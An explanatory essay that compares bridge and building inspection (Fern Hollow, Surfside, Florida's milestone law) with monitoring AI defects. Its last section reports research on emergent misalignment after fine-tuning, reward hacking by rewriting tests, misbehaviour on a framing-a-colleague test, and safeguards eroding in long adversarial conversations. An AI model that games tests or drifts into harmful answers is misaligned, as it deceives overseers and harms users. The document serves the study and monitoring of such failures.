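Corrosion causes much of the damage to bridges and buildings, and its rate is hard to predict for a particular structure. Much of the steel is hidden, so inspectors have to judge its condition from stains and cracks on the surface.

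The usual inspection interval for American bridges is 24 months. Such intervals generally come from experience managing almost 600,000 bridges, not from the performance of particular materials or designs, according to the foreword to *Proposed Guideline for Reliability-Based Bridge Inspection Practices* (Washer, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2014). A new bridge, which will probably have only minor problems in its first decade, gets the same routine inspection as a 50-year-old one near the end of its life. *Risk-based bridge inspection practices*, a study of Indiana's bridges, states that no quantitative evidence shows 24 months is the right interval for the desired level of safety. Inspecting bridges in good condition also leaves inspectors less time for those in bad condition.

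Under the Air Force's half-life rule, a two-year inspection interval is short enough only if damage takes at least four years to grow from noticeable to dangerous, so that inspectors have two chances to find it. That is usually a safe assumption for steel rusting in the open, but it is much less safe for a crack that lengthens in sudden jumps, like the one in the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis.

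### From the Silver Bridge to the 2022 standards

The Silver Bridge collapse of 1967, which began at a small crack hidden inside a joint, led Congress to order national inspection standards the following year. According to *Happy 50th Anniversary* (Hartmann and Weingroff, 2021), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) introduced the first federal bridge safety programme on 27 April 1971. Trained inspectors had to examine each bridge at least every two years and write a report listing any repairs it needed.

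The programme also gave the government a national list of its bridges. By November 1971 the FHWA put the number of highway bridges at 563,500 and classed 88,900 of them, about one in six, as critically deficient.

At first, the standards covered only bridges on roads that qualified for federal money, but Congress extended them to all public roads in 1978. In 1988 the FHWA added special inspections for underwater parts and for fracture-critical members. Fracture-critical members are steel parts in tension whose failure would bring down some or all of the bridge, and inspectors have to examine them from within arm's length. From 1993, states also had to report what they had done about critical findings, which are defects that need immediate attention.

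The latest revision, FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022), took effect in June 2022. It keeps 24 months as the usual interval but gives states two methods for setting a different one. The simpler method allows 48 months between routine inspections for a bridge that meets a fixed set of criteria. The more rigorous method allows some intervals of up to 72 months. States can also shorten the interval for a bridge in poor condition, either for the whole bridge or only for the part that causes concern.

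According to FHWA guidance, both methods draw on the work of Washer and colleagues, who have a panel of engineers familiar with a state's bridges judge how likely each part is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. A part that scores high on both needs frequent inspection. They tried this on bridges in Texas and Oregon, checking the proposed intervals against past records. The method sorts bridges by risk so that inspectors can focus on the riskiest ones. It doesn't predict when a particular bridge will become unsafe, which is what a growth calculation is meant to do for an aircraft part.

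The FHWA expected longer inspection intervals to save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years, depending mainly on whether 30% or 65% of the eligible bridges moved to 48-month intervals. It believed the rule as a whole would benefit society but could not quantify the benefits. Safety will improve only if states use the time they save to inspect their worst bridges more thoroughly.

### Fourteen inspections of the Fern Hollow Bridge

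More frequent inspection did not prevent the collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh, which inspectors had examined 14 times since 2005 and at least once a year since 2014. At about 6:37 a.m. on 28 January 2022, the bridge fell about 100 feet (30 m) into a park, taking a bus and four cars with it. A fifth car drove off the broken end. Traffic was light because snow had delayed the schools. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured.

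The Fern Hollow Bridge stood on four legs of weathering steel, an alloy that builders can leave unpainted because its first layer of rust protects the metal underneath. The layer forms properly only if the steel can dry out. Clogged drains sent water down the legs, and wet debris collected at the bottom. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the collapse to a tie plate that had rusted until it broke. The plate was a short piece of steel across the lower part of the southwest leg.

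In 2005 inspectors recorded holes of up to 2 by 4 inches (5 by 10 cm) in that leg. By 2015 they were reporting holes a foot (30 cm) square in the legs. Calendar schedules work best for damage like this, which was visible and took more than 16 years to cause a collapse. Every inspection report from 2007 onwards, except the one in 2014, recommended repairing the legs.

Pennsylvania gives each recommended repair a priority code. The legs got a 2, which meant the city should repair them within 24 months. Pittsburgh dealt with the more urgent repairs, coded 0 and 1, but left almost all the 2s undone. In 2018 the state required extra inspections because the city had not corrected some road signs, including the weight-limit signs, which had a more urgent code than the holes in the legs. In 2007 the city had also planned to coat the legs against rust, but it postponed the work because of the weather,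 and investigators found no evidence that anyone did it later.

As with the MD-11's bearing, a list was part of the problem, because the state's contractors had left the legs off the plan of fracture-critical members. The engineer who signed the 2016 plan thought the legs were in compression, and a part in compression can't crack open the way a part in tension can. Most of the lower leg was in compression, but the tie plate was in tension. Pennsylvania's guidance gave holes in certain fracture-critical members as an example of code 0, which requires action within seven days. The NTSB thinks the city would probably have acted if the legs had been on the plan, because it completed the other code 0 repairs.

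The engineers who calculated the bridge's safe load in 2014 made three errors, each of which made the result too high. They assumed 3 inches of asphalt, but the bridge carried nearly twice as much. They assumed that the bracing between the legs still worked, although only cables remained effective. They also averaged the metal loss over the full length of each leg, which understated the damage at the worst spots. For example, if rust removes half the thickness of a plate along 5% of its length, the average loss is only 2.5%, but the plate is half as thick where it will break.

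The calculation gave a weight limit of 26 tons. Correcting all three errors would have lowered it to under 3 tons, and federal rules would have required the city to close the bridge. Rust was the decisive factor, since an uncorroded bridge could have carried ordinary legal loads even with 6 inches of asphalt, while the corroded southwest leg couldn't support them with 3 inches.

The inspectors also made mistakes, such as not scraping off the rust before measuring, which led them to overestimate how much sound metal remained. They rated the main structure 4 on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), but the FHWA later analyzed it and rated it 3 or 2. Even so, the NTSB doubts that better measurements alone would have led the city to repair the legs, because the inspectors had already reported the damage and recommended repairs. It names the city's failure to act on those reports as the probable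 cause. A correct load calculation would have been harder to ignore because it would have legally required closing the bridge.

Federal oversight was better at checking whether inspections took place. The FHWA reviews each state's programme every year on 23 measures, and Pennsylvania had met most of them. One measure covers critical findings, but none covers the less urgent repairs that Pittsburgh had left undone. In the review year that ended two months after the collapse, the FHWA sampled 19 load calculations from other parts of the state and found serious problems in seven.

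The new national standards came out just over three months after the collapse and set a minimum definition of the critical findings that states must report to the FHWA. A main structure rated 2 qualifies. A rating of 3 is not enough on its own, though it would have been under the original proposal.

Pittsburgh has since recalculated the safe loads of its road bridges. As a result, it closed the Charles Anderson Bridge in 2023 and restricted traffic on two others. Recalculation can reveal a danger that repeated inspections have missed, and it would probably have done so at Surfside.

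### How the Surfside pool deck failed

At about 1:22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, most of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of 136 apartments on the Florida coast, collapsed. Ninety-eight people died. The building was 40 years old, and no storm or explosion came before the collapse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, spent five years investigating and considered two dozen ways the failure could have started. In its technical findings, NIST (2026) concludes that the failure began under the pool deck about three weeks before the building fell.

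The deck was a reinforced concrete slab above a garage, and most of it rested directly on columns, without beams. In such a structure, the slab's weight pushes down around each column while the column pushes up, so the slab bends over the column and diagonal cracks open inside the concrete. If one of these cracks becomes too wide, its faces can no longer pass the load across. The connection then loses most of its strength, and the slab can drop as if the column had punched through it, a failure engineers call punching shear.

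In a video presentation, NIST (2026) dates the first of these failures to early June and the second, at the neighbouring column, to about a week before the collapse. Its press release puts both in early June. The slab sagged, probably by an inch or two (25 to 50 mm), but did not fall. It acted partly as a very flat arch and passed its load to the surrounding columns. Its connections to those columns were also too weak, and the extra load left them close to failure.

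In the early hours of 24 June, the connections between the deck and its columns began to fail one after another. The deck fell into the garage, and its northern edge tore away from the tower. This damaged two joints where tower columns passed through the lowest floor. The concrete there was weaker than in the columns themselves, and most of each joint had none of the steel hoops that stop a column's upright bars from buckling. Each joint held up 13 storeys. A few minutes later the load crushed both joints, and the middle of the tower came down. It pulled the east part sideways until that fell too.

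NIST had full-scale copies of these joints built in a university laboratory. When the engineers broke away the deck, the joint lost strength, the column began to drop and its steel buckled. This result supports the account of how a failure outside the tower spread into it. The exact order in which the deck's other connections failed is less certain, and NIST accepts that small variations would fit the evidence equally well.

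A stronger joint at the edge of the tower might have limited the disaster to the deck and garage. In aircraft terms, the slab had some fail-safe capacity, since it stood for at least a week after losing two connections, but the tower had too little to survive the loss of the deck.

### Why corrosion was not the main cause

NIST found corrosion in Champlain Towers South, the seaside building that collapsed in Surfside, but it attributes most of the building's weakness to the original design and construction.

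An engineering firm working for NIST checked the building's design against the codes in force when it was built. In some places, the pool deck as designed had less than half the required strength. The builders weakened it further by departing from the drawings. They spaced the upper reinforcing bars near columns 20% to 40% farther apart than specified, leaving roughly 17% to 29% fewer bars. At one column, only two bars in each direction passed over the top instead of four.

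They also set the upper bars too low, under about 2 inches of concrete instead of three-quarters of an inch. A slab's resistance to punching depends on its effective depth, the distance from the upper steel to the underside. Engineers roughly estimate the resisting area by multiplying this depth by the length of a line drawn around the column at half the depth from its face. For a column 400 mm square and an effective depth of 200 mm, the area is 4 × (400 + 200) × 200, or 480,000 square millimetres. Lowering the steel by 32 mm, as at Surfside, reduces the area by about 20%, to about 382,000 square millimetres. Lower and sparser steel also lets the slab bend more, so the diagonal cracks open wider at the same load.

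The building's owners later added weight to the deck. Large planters that were not on the original drawings held palm trees there for much of the building's life. In 1996 and 1997, after finding leaks and rusting steel, the condominium association had the deck repaired and waterproofed. The contractors removed most of the original tiles but added new paving on a bed of sand. The repair was a sensible response to corrosion, but it increased the load on a slab that was already too weak, and nobody seems to have checked whether the slab could carry it.

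The design faults had been there since 1981 and the extra paving since the 1990s, so they do not by themselves explain why the collapse happened in June 2021. NIST found no sudden overload or other event that would account for the timing. It concludes that corrosion of the steel most likely used up the remaining safety margin.

Direct evidence that corrosion weakened the deck's connections is limited. Corrosion varied greatly from bar to bar, and investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections, so they relied on corroded bars found nearby, salt levels in the concrete, and laboratory tests. For the tests, engineers built eight full-scale copies of the connections, corroded the steel in some of them with salt water and an electric current, and loaded the copies until they broke. Moderate corrosion could significantly reduce the connections' strength.

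Mistakes in design and construction can make a connection fail from corrosion that it would otherwise survive. Suppose a properly built connection can carry twice its actual load. If corrosion removes 20% of its strength, it can still carry 1.6 times the load. But if mistakes left it able to carry only 1.2 times the load, the same 20% loss reduces that to 0.96 times the load, and it fails. The rate of corrosion determines when this happens.

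Measuring the corrosion at Surfside would not have given the association a reliable warning, because the amount of damage at which a structure fails, the equivalent of a critical crack size, depends on its original strength. The engineers who looked at the rust had no calculation of how little corrosion the slab could withstand.

NIST also ruled out several popular explanations, including sinkholes, storm surge and the roof repairs then in progress. Residents had felt vibrations while workers building a neighbouring tower drove steel sheets into the ground as close as 9 feet (2.7 m) to the basement wall. NIST's measurements and models indicate that these vibrations were too weak to damage the critical connections.

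### The warnings before the collapse

Miami-Dade County required most larger buildings to pass a structural and electrical inspection at 40 years, which for Champlain Towers South meant 2021. To prepare, its condominium association hired the engineering firm Morabito Consultants, which reported in October 2018 that failed waterproofing had caused "major structural damage" to the slab below the pool deck. The firm also found many cracks in the garage. It warned that the deterioration would speed up unless the association replaced the waterproofing soon, but it did not warn that the building might collapse.

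The association took more than two years to agree on how to pay. In April 2021 it approved a $15 million programme, an average of about $110,000 per apartment. Roof work had begun by June, but the main concrete repairs had not.

By then the deck was visibly moving. NIST reconstructed the signs from photographs and interviews:

| Time before the tower fell | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| About three weeks | A long crack in a planter wall; a nearby gate jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch (13 mm) |
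| About one week | The gate jammed again after dropping about an inch (25 mm); water streamed down all four sides of a garage column |
| 17 hours | A gap had opened between a planter and the deck |
| 9 hours | Water dripped through a crack in the garage ceiling, and one side of the crack was lower than the other |
| 3 hours | The drip had become a steady flow |
| 6 minutes | Residents saw that the parking deck had fallen |

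NIST's *Champlain Towers South Investigation Nears Completion of Technical Work*, an update from September 2025, also mentions a sliding glass door that came off its frame. Most of these signs were close together, but the pattern was less obvious at the time than it is on a plan of the deck, because different people saw different signs and each sign had an innocent explanation. For example, the garage had leaked for years, and a gate can jam for ordinary reasons.

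The dates are also less exact than they appear in the table. A photograph shows the planter damaged in early June, but the previous photograph, which shows no damage, was taken 14 months earlier. Some of the other dates depend on what witnesses remembered after the collapse. The physical evidence still fits NIST's calculations well, since the damaged planter and the wet column stood near the two connections that NIST calculated were likely to fail first.

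### Which inspection could have helped

The 2018 condition survey found a lot of deterioration. If the association had acted on it at once, new waterproofing would have slowed the corrosion, and removing the paving and sand added in the 1990s would have taken weight off the slab. The work might have postponed the collapse for years, and it might have led someone to discover how weak the slab was. But a condition survey compares a building with its original condition, which was the main problem here. Annual surveys would have recorded more rust and cracks without showing how close the slab was to failure.

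Recalculating the original design would have been more likely to reveal the weakness. NIST's contractor found severe shortfalls by comparing the design with the code of its day, and an engineer could have made the same check in any year since 1981. Finding the misplaced steel would have taken slightly more work, because it required scanning the concrete or drilling a few samples. If engineers had known that parts of the deck had half the required strength, they could have propped it up within days and strengthened it later.

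Nobody routinely does these design checks for apartment buildings, and there are reasonable arguments against requiring them for all buildings: old drawings are often missing, the checks are expensive, and many sound buildings fall short of present codes. A narrower rule could avoid much of the cost by requiring engineers to check only the parts whose failure could spread, and only when a building shows structural damage or its owner plans to add weight. Champlain Towers South would have needed a check under this rule in 1996 and again in 2018.

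The third possibility was a quick response to the new cracks. No fixed schedule could have provided this, because inspectors would have had to come about every ten days to get two chances to catch the damage between the first failed connection and the collapse. But staff or residents could have called an engineer when the gate dropped and the ceiling moved. An engineer who saw water pouring down a column where the slab had sunk would have had good reason to close the deck and garage, and perhaps the tower, even without knowing anything about the original design. People who notice a jammed gate or a new leak therefore need someone to tell, and that person has to compare the reports.

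### Florida's inspection and reserve laws

Florida passed a statewide law in May 2022, with inspection rules in section 553.899 of the Florida Statutes. As amended in 2025, the rules cover condominium and cooperative buildings with at least three habitable storeys. An architect or engineer must carry out a "milestone inspection" by the end of the year in which the building turns 30, and another every ten years after that. Local authorities can require the first inspection at 25 years if conditions such as nearby salt water justify it. The original law required it at 25 years for all buildings within three miles of the coast, but legislators changed this in 2023. Buildings that had already turned 30 by July 2022 had until the end of 2024 to complete their first inspection.

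The first phase is a visual examination. If it reveals substantial structural deterioration, the inspector begins a second phase, which can include opening the concrete or testing it. Repairs must begin within 365 days of the second report. Pittsburgh had no such deadline for repairing the legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge; the repairs had only a priority code, which the city could ignore.

Champlain Towers South would have had milestone inspections in 2011 and 2021 under the 30-year rule, or in 2006 and 2016 under the 25-year rule. Inspections on either schedule would probably have found the corrosion before the 2018 survey did. They would not necessarily have exposed the weak design, because under the statute the inspection is not meant to determine whether a building complies with the building code. The statute also excludes cracks, sagging and leaks from its definition of substantial deterioration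 unless the inspector judges them to be signs of such deterioration. This avoids an expensive investigation of every stained ceiling, but the result depends heavily on one person's judgement on one visit.

The second part of the law requires associations to commission a reserve study at least every ten years. The study estimates the remaining life and replacement cost of the roof, structure, waterproofing and other major items, and associations must then save toward those costs. Owners could previously vote to put little or nothing aside. For budgets adopted from 31 December 2024, owners in buildings that need a study can no longer waive these contributions.

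Many owners objected to the cost, especially retired people on fixed incomes who faced higher monthly fees and large repair bills at the same time. In 2025 legislators eased the requirements by moving the deadline for the first study from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, with a further year for some associations that combine it with a milestone inspection. They also let associations borrow to meet their reserve obligations, with the owners' approval, and pause contributions for up to two years to pay for repairs recommended in a milestone inspection.

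The objection is partly valid, because current owners are paying for what earlier ones failed to save. At Surfside, the $15 million bill came to about $110,000 for each of the 136 apartments. If owners had saved for it over 40 years, each apartment's share would have been about $230 a month, ignoring interest and inflation. Pausing contributions helps owners pay for urgent work but leaves less for the next repair.

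The 2025 amendments also require local authorities to tell the state how many buildings need milestone inspections and how many have completed them. Those figures should make compliance easier to judge, but they don't measure the quality of the inspections.

NIST may recommend further changes in its final report, which does not seem to have appeared yet. According to the Miami Herald's *New report says Surfside collapse was set in motion weeks earlier* (2026), the report will include recommendations for building codes and condominium associations, and NIST plans to publish a draft first.

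## Whether AI systems have a defect that grows slowly and can be measured

A metal bracket changes slightly every time it carries a load, but an AI model does not change when people use it. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same when the model answers questions. A copy that has answered a billion questions is identical to one that has answered none, so counting uses, the way an airline counts flights, gives no information about the model's condition.

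The model's behaviour can still change, and three kinds of change might be slow defects. The model may drift as developers train it further, which alters the weights. Its accuracy may fall as the data it receives change, for example when a hospital starts keeping its records differently. Its safeguards may weaken over a conversation much longer than those the developers tested. Someone may also put the model to a new use, much as the Air Force's training command did with the T-38, but a new use begins on a particular day and does not grow.

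Engineers can schedule inspections for a crack because it has four properties, which can serve as tests for AI:

- It has a size that an instrument can measure.
- Its growth follows a law, so engineers can predict its future size from its present one.
- It has a critical size, which engineers can calculate before anything breaks.
- It takes long enough to grow from detectable to critical for someone to find and repair it.

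### Drift during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

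To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask the model harmless questions and have a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. Answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. Repeating this test throughout training takes a lot of computation, so *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sign inside the model that takes less computation to check.

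As a model reads a prompt, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Before fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues gave each model opposite instructions, such as to be safe and responsible or to ignore all safety constraints. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for harmlessness. They used the same method to find directions for honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

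Every ten training steps, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and ran it on 115 neutral prompts. They measured how far its average activations had moved along each of the seven directions. They then used a statistical formula, fitted to other training runs, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven distances. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its true share was above 6%.

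The main test used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three sets of training data that were new to the monitor. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised five false alarms among the other 251 (2.0%). A monitor that used only training loss, the error figure that developers routinely watch, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Those figures are not directly comparable with aviation's usual 90%, although they look better, because that standard applies to cracks of one stated size. The 217 dangerous checkpoints included some with rates far above 6%, which are easier to catch. In a further test with advice about extreme sports, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints. Those it missed all had true rates between 6% and 8.4%.

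The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it first raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. No inspection interval would be short enough if crossing the line were irreversible, like a wing breaking. But a model in training usually has no users, so the developer can discard the bad checkpoint and return to an earlier one. Harm comes only if someone releases the model, so a late alarm is much more useful here than in flight.

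It is also unclear what counts as the size of the defect. A single direction, a combination of the seven, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. Yet at points where two runs of the same model had moved about equally far along it, one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. Harmless training also causes drift. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the dangerous sports advice with sensible answers to the same questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.5%, but two of the models still drifted 65% and 72% as far as they had with the dangerous advice. The monitor works because it uses the pattern across all seven directions, so no single distance is equivalent to crack length.

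Nghiem and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Drift then built up over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights, drift reached its full extent by step 10, so there was almost no growth to track, and the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight model. Recalibrating it on that model cut the misses to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when the run began, perhaps because it measures movement away from the starting point.

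In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) had less success with internal signals. They trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice and tracked how sharply the added weights changed direction. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a turn at around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. Later phases produced many turns, whether the model was getting better or worse.

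The two results are compatible because Nghiem and colleagues measured activations and calibrated them against behaviour, while Rao and colleagues looked for an uncalibrated signal in the weights. But they leave developers roughly in the position of an inspector who must run a new detection trial of the instrument for every type of part.

Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in their first results. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths matched, risky advice could misalign the model again.

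### Whether the change is gradual or sudden

A cut-off can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the judge's score for an answer falls from 60 to 31, the share of misaligned answers stays the same, but a further drop of two points makes that answer count as misaligned. Nadaf found that the judge gave only about ten different scores, so the result depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

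The choice of cut-off also matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how much a type of additional training reduced emergent misalignment. The reduction was 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 with a cut-off of 40. Changing the cut-off made the measured reduction about four times larger, whereas an inspector who switched rulers would still find a crack to be about the same length.

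Nadaf therefore used a continuous measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed acceptable one. By this measure, training on insecure code pushed a model with 14 billion weights towards misalignment from the first step. The calculated effect of that step also predicted fairly well on which questions the model would shift most by step 375, with a correlation of about 0.8.

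This is good evidence for gradual change, but weaker evidence that the measure tracks danger. The measure also rose when Nadaf trained the model on the harmless, educational version of the code. The judge rated the models trained on insecure code no worse, marking 1.8% to 5.2% of their answers as misaligned, against 4.5% to 8% for those trained on the educational version.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something closer to a crack below the limit of detection. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples. One pattern in the activations, which they linked to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, strengthened noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad. The usual test found no misaligned answers at that level, but it found some when the bad share reached 25% for health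 advice and 75% for code.

The experiment shows that an internal check can be more sensitive than a behavioural one. However, each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show how long a single model would take to go from the first internal sign to the first behavioural one.

The damage was also easy to reverse. A little over a hundred examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Quick fixes like this need careful checking, given the length problem that Rao and colleagues found, but a crack in a metal part does not heal when the next few loads are light.

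### Reward hacking and a possible growth law

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check a program. Reward hacking has a feedback loop similar to the one in crack growth, because training makes a successful hack more common, which produces more successes to learn from.

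Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, came closest to a growth law. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes and built a simulator of how the behaviour spreads. For each problem, it tracks the shares of answers that are correct, hacked or neither. In simplified form, the update at each training step is:

new share ∝ a × current share + b

Here *a* strengthens or weakens what the model already does, and *b* adds the effect of what it has just learned on other problems. Both depend on which answers happened to come up at that step, so the simulator gives a range of outcomes instead of a single curve.

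A hypothetical case shows how such a process can look sudden. Suppose 0.1% of answers are hacks at first and each step multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.1. Hacking reaches 50% after about 72 steps, but stays below 10% for the first 49. If each step produces 256 answers, about the average in these experiments, a perfect detector has a 90% chance of finding at least one hack once the rate reaches 0.9%, at about step 23. That leaves 49 steps before hacks make up half the answers. Under the Air Force's half-life rule, checks would be about 25 steps apart.

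Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict when hacking would reach 50% in a model with 4 billion weights. Across eight training plans, the predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, presumably because repeat runs varied so much.

Deng and colleagues also used the predictions to choose four new orders for presenting the problems, and hacking took 96.6% longer to reach half of all answers than with four ordinary orders. Reordering the problems this way is like lowering the everyday stress on a part. Generating more answers per problem and starting with the easy problems both tended to make hacking happen sooner.

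But the starting rate did not reliably predict how soon hacking would reach 50%. One model hacked more often at the outset and still took longer to get there. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same set of problems, and Deng and colleagues tested it on two small models and two loopholes. They define hacking as dominant at 50%, but no particular danger begins at that rate.

The link between hacking and wider harm is even weaker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack became broadly misaligned. Most of their models learned to hack, but broad misalignment followed inconsistently. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point misbehaved 65% and 39%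 of the time on a test about framing a colleague. One larger model learned to hack and then stopped.

Golechha and colleagues report the level of misalignment at every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking peaked. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether misalignment from reward hacking builds up slowly or appears all at once.

Activations may also give some warning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear inside a model before they appear in its answer, though the pattern differs between models. These signs appear while the model is writing a single answer, so only an automatic system could act on them.

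### Accuracy that falls after release

Hospitals use much simpler models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of needing intensive care. The model stays the same while patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

Such a model can fail in two ways. It may rank patients badly, giving high scores to people who turn out to be fine. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. Or the model may rank patients well but give the wrong percentages, which is a failure of calibration. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

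Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months:

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
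| Outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The decline was gradual, and calibration generally slipped before ranking did. Kopanitsa's averages for the first three, six and nine months allow a rough check for a growth law. If every month counts equally, the calibration slope was about 0.08 below its original value in the first quarter, 0.14 in the second and 0.20 in the third, so it fell by a further 0.06 each quarter. At that rate, the average loss after month 6 would have been around 0.3. It was actually 0.23, so the decline must have slowed sharply after the first nine months, whereas the growth of a crack speeds up.

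In other hospitals, accuracy fell in steps or hardly at all. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a formula that flags US veterans at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Of the veterans it flagged in 2016, 18.3% had one of those outcomes. That share had barely changed by 2018, then fell to 15.7% for 2019 and 14.3% for 2020, as the pandemic arrived. It fell partly because these outcomes became rarer among all veterans, which makes more flags false even if the formula ranks veterans by risk as well as before. Nobody could have used the three years of flat measurements to predict the drop.

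Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a model that forecasts how many emergency patients an Australian hospital will admit (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). They trained it on patients from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training, but its daily forecast was wrong by 7.4 beds on average. The worst quarter came in early 2022, during the region's first large wave of COVID-19. Regular retraining cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. Retraining every six months worked as well as every three, which gives a measured maintenance interval, though for one hospital only.

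*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a similar problem in a dental model fitted to 2016 data. In 2024 the model still ranked people almost as well, with its AUROC down from 0.864 to 0.850, but only 79 people had severe tooth loss for every 100 it predicted, compared with 101 at the start.

A model can still rank patients well ten years after its training data were collected. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong study, a model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 for patients in 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a survey in which accuracy declined in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data, but calls such decline a risk rather than a certainty.

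Measuring the damage takes time, because a hospital can check a prediction only when it knows what happened to the patient. In Kopanitsa's study, the wait was one to three days for patients getting worse on wards and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. Missing or late input data were visible at once and often increased before or along with the loss of calibration. They are useful as an alarm but don't measure how wrong the predictions have become.

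According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift. Hospitals and manufacturers therefore have to choose their own limits. *AEGIS*, a monitoring framework designed around US and EU rules, gives an example for a sepsis model. Clinicians review the model if it catches fewer than 66% of cases, and the framework rejects it below 65%. These limits are clear, but so close together that a review may give almost no warning.

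Those levels also differ from a critical crack size. A cracked wing carries its load normally until it breaks, whereas a slightly worse sepsis model misses slightly more patients every week. A hospital can weigh the harm from those errors and decide when they become unacceptable, but no sudden failure marks that point.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. The developer's instructions usually come at the start, and they may affect its replies less as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites experiments in which LLaMA-2-70B, by now an old model, drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites more recent evidence that several types of model follow instructions less well as conversations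 get longer.

Such drift may level off, unlike a fatigue crack under steady loading. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in both artificial and realistic tasks, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. This could happen if, for example, each turn added one unit of drift and removed 20% of the drift already present. Drift would then level off at five units, and if that amount were harmless, the conversation could go on indefinitely.

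Failures can also come suddenly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models to see when the models began contradicting their earlier answers. An abrupt change of subject sharply raised the risk, but a large total change since the start lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt, but it may also be that only conversations less prone to contradiction last long enough to change that much. The researchers' monitor flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first contradiction, which is better warning than Nghiem and colleagues achieved during training.

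A contradiction is not necessarily dangerous, but safety can also decline during a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim without special tricks. Models that responded safely at first sometimes stopped doing so, in some cases even though the user had not increased the pressure. The measured rates depend partly on which model judged the replies.

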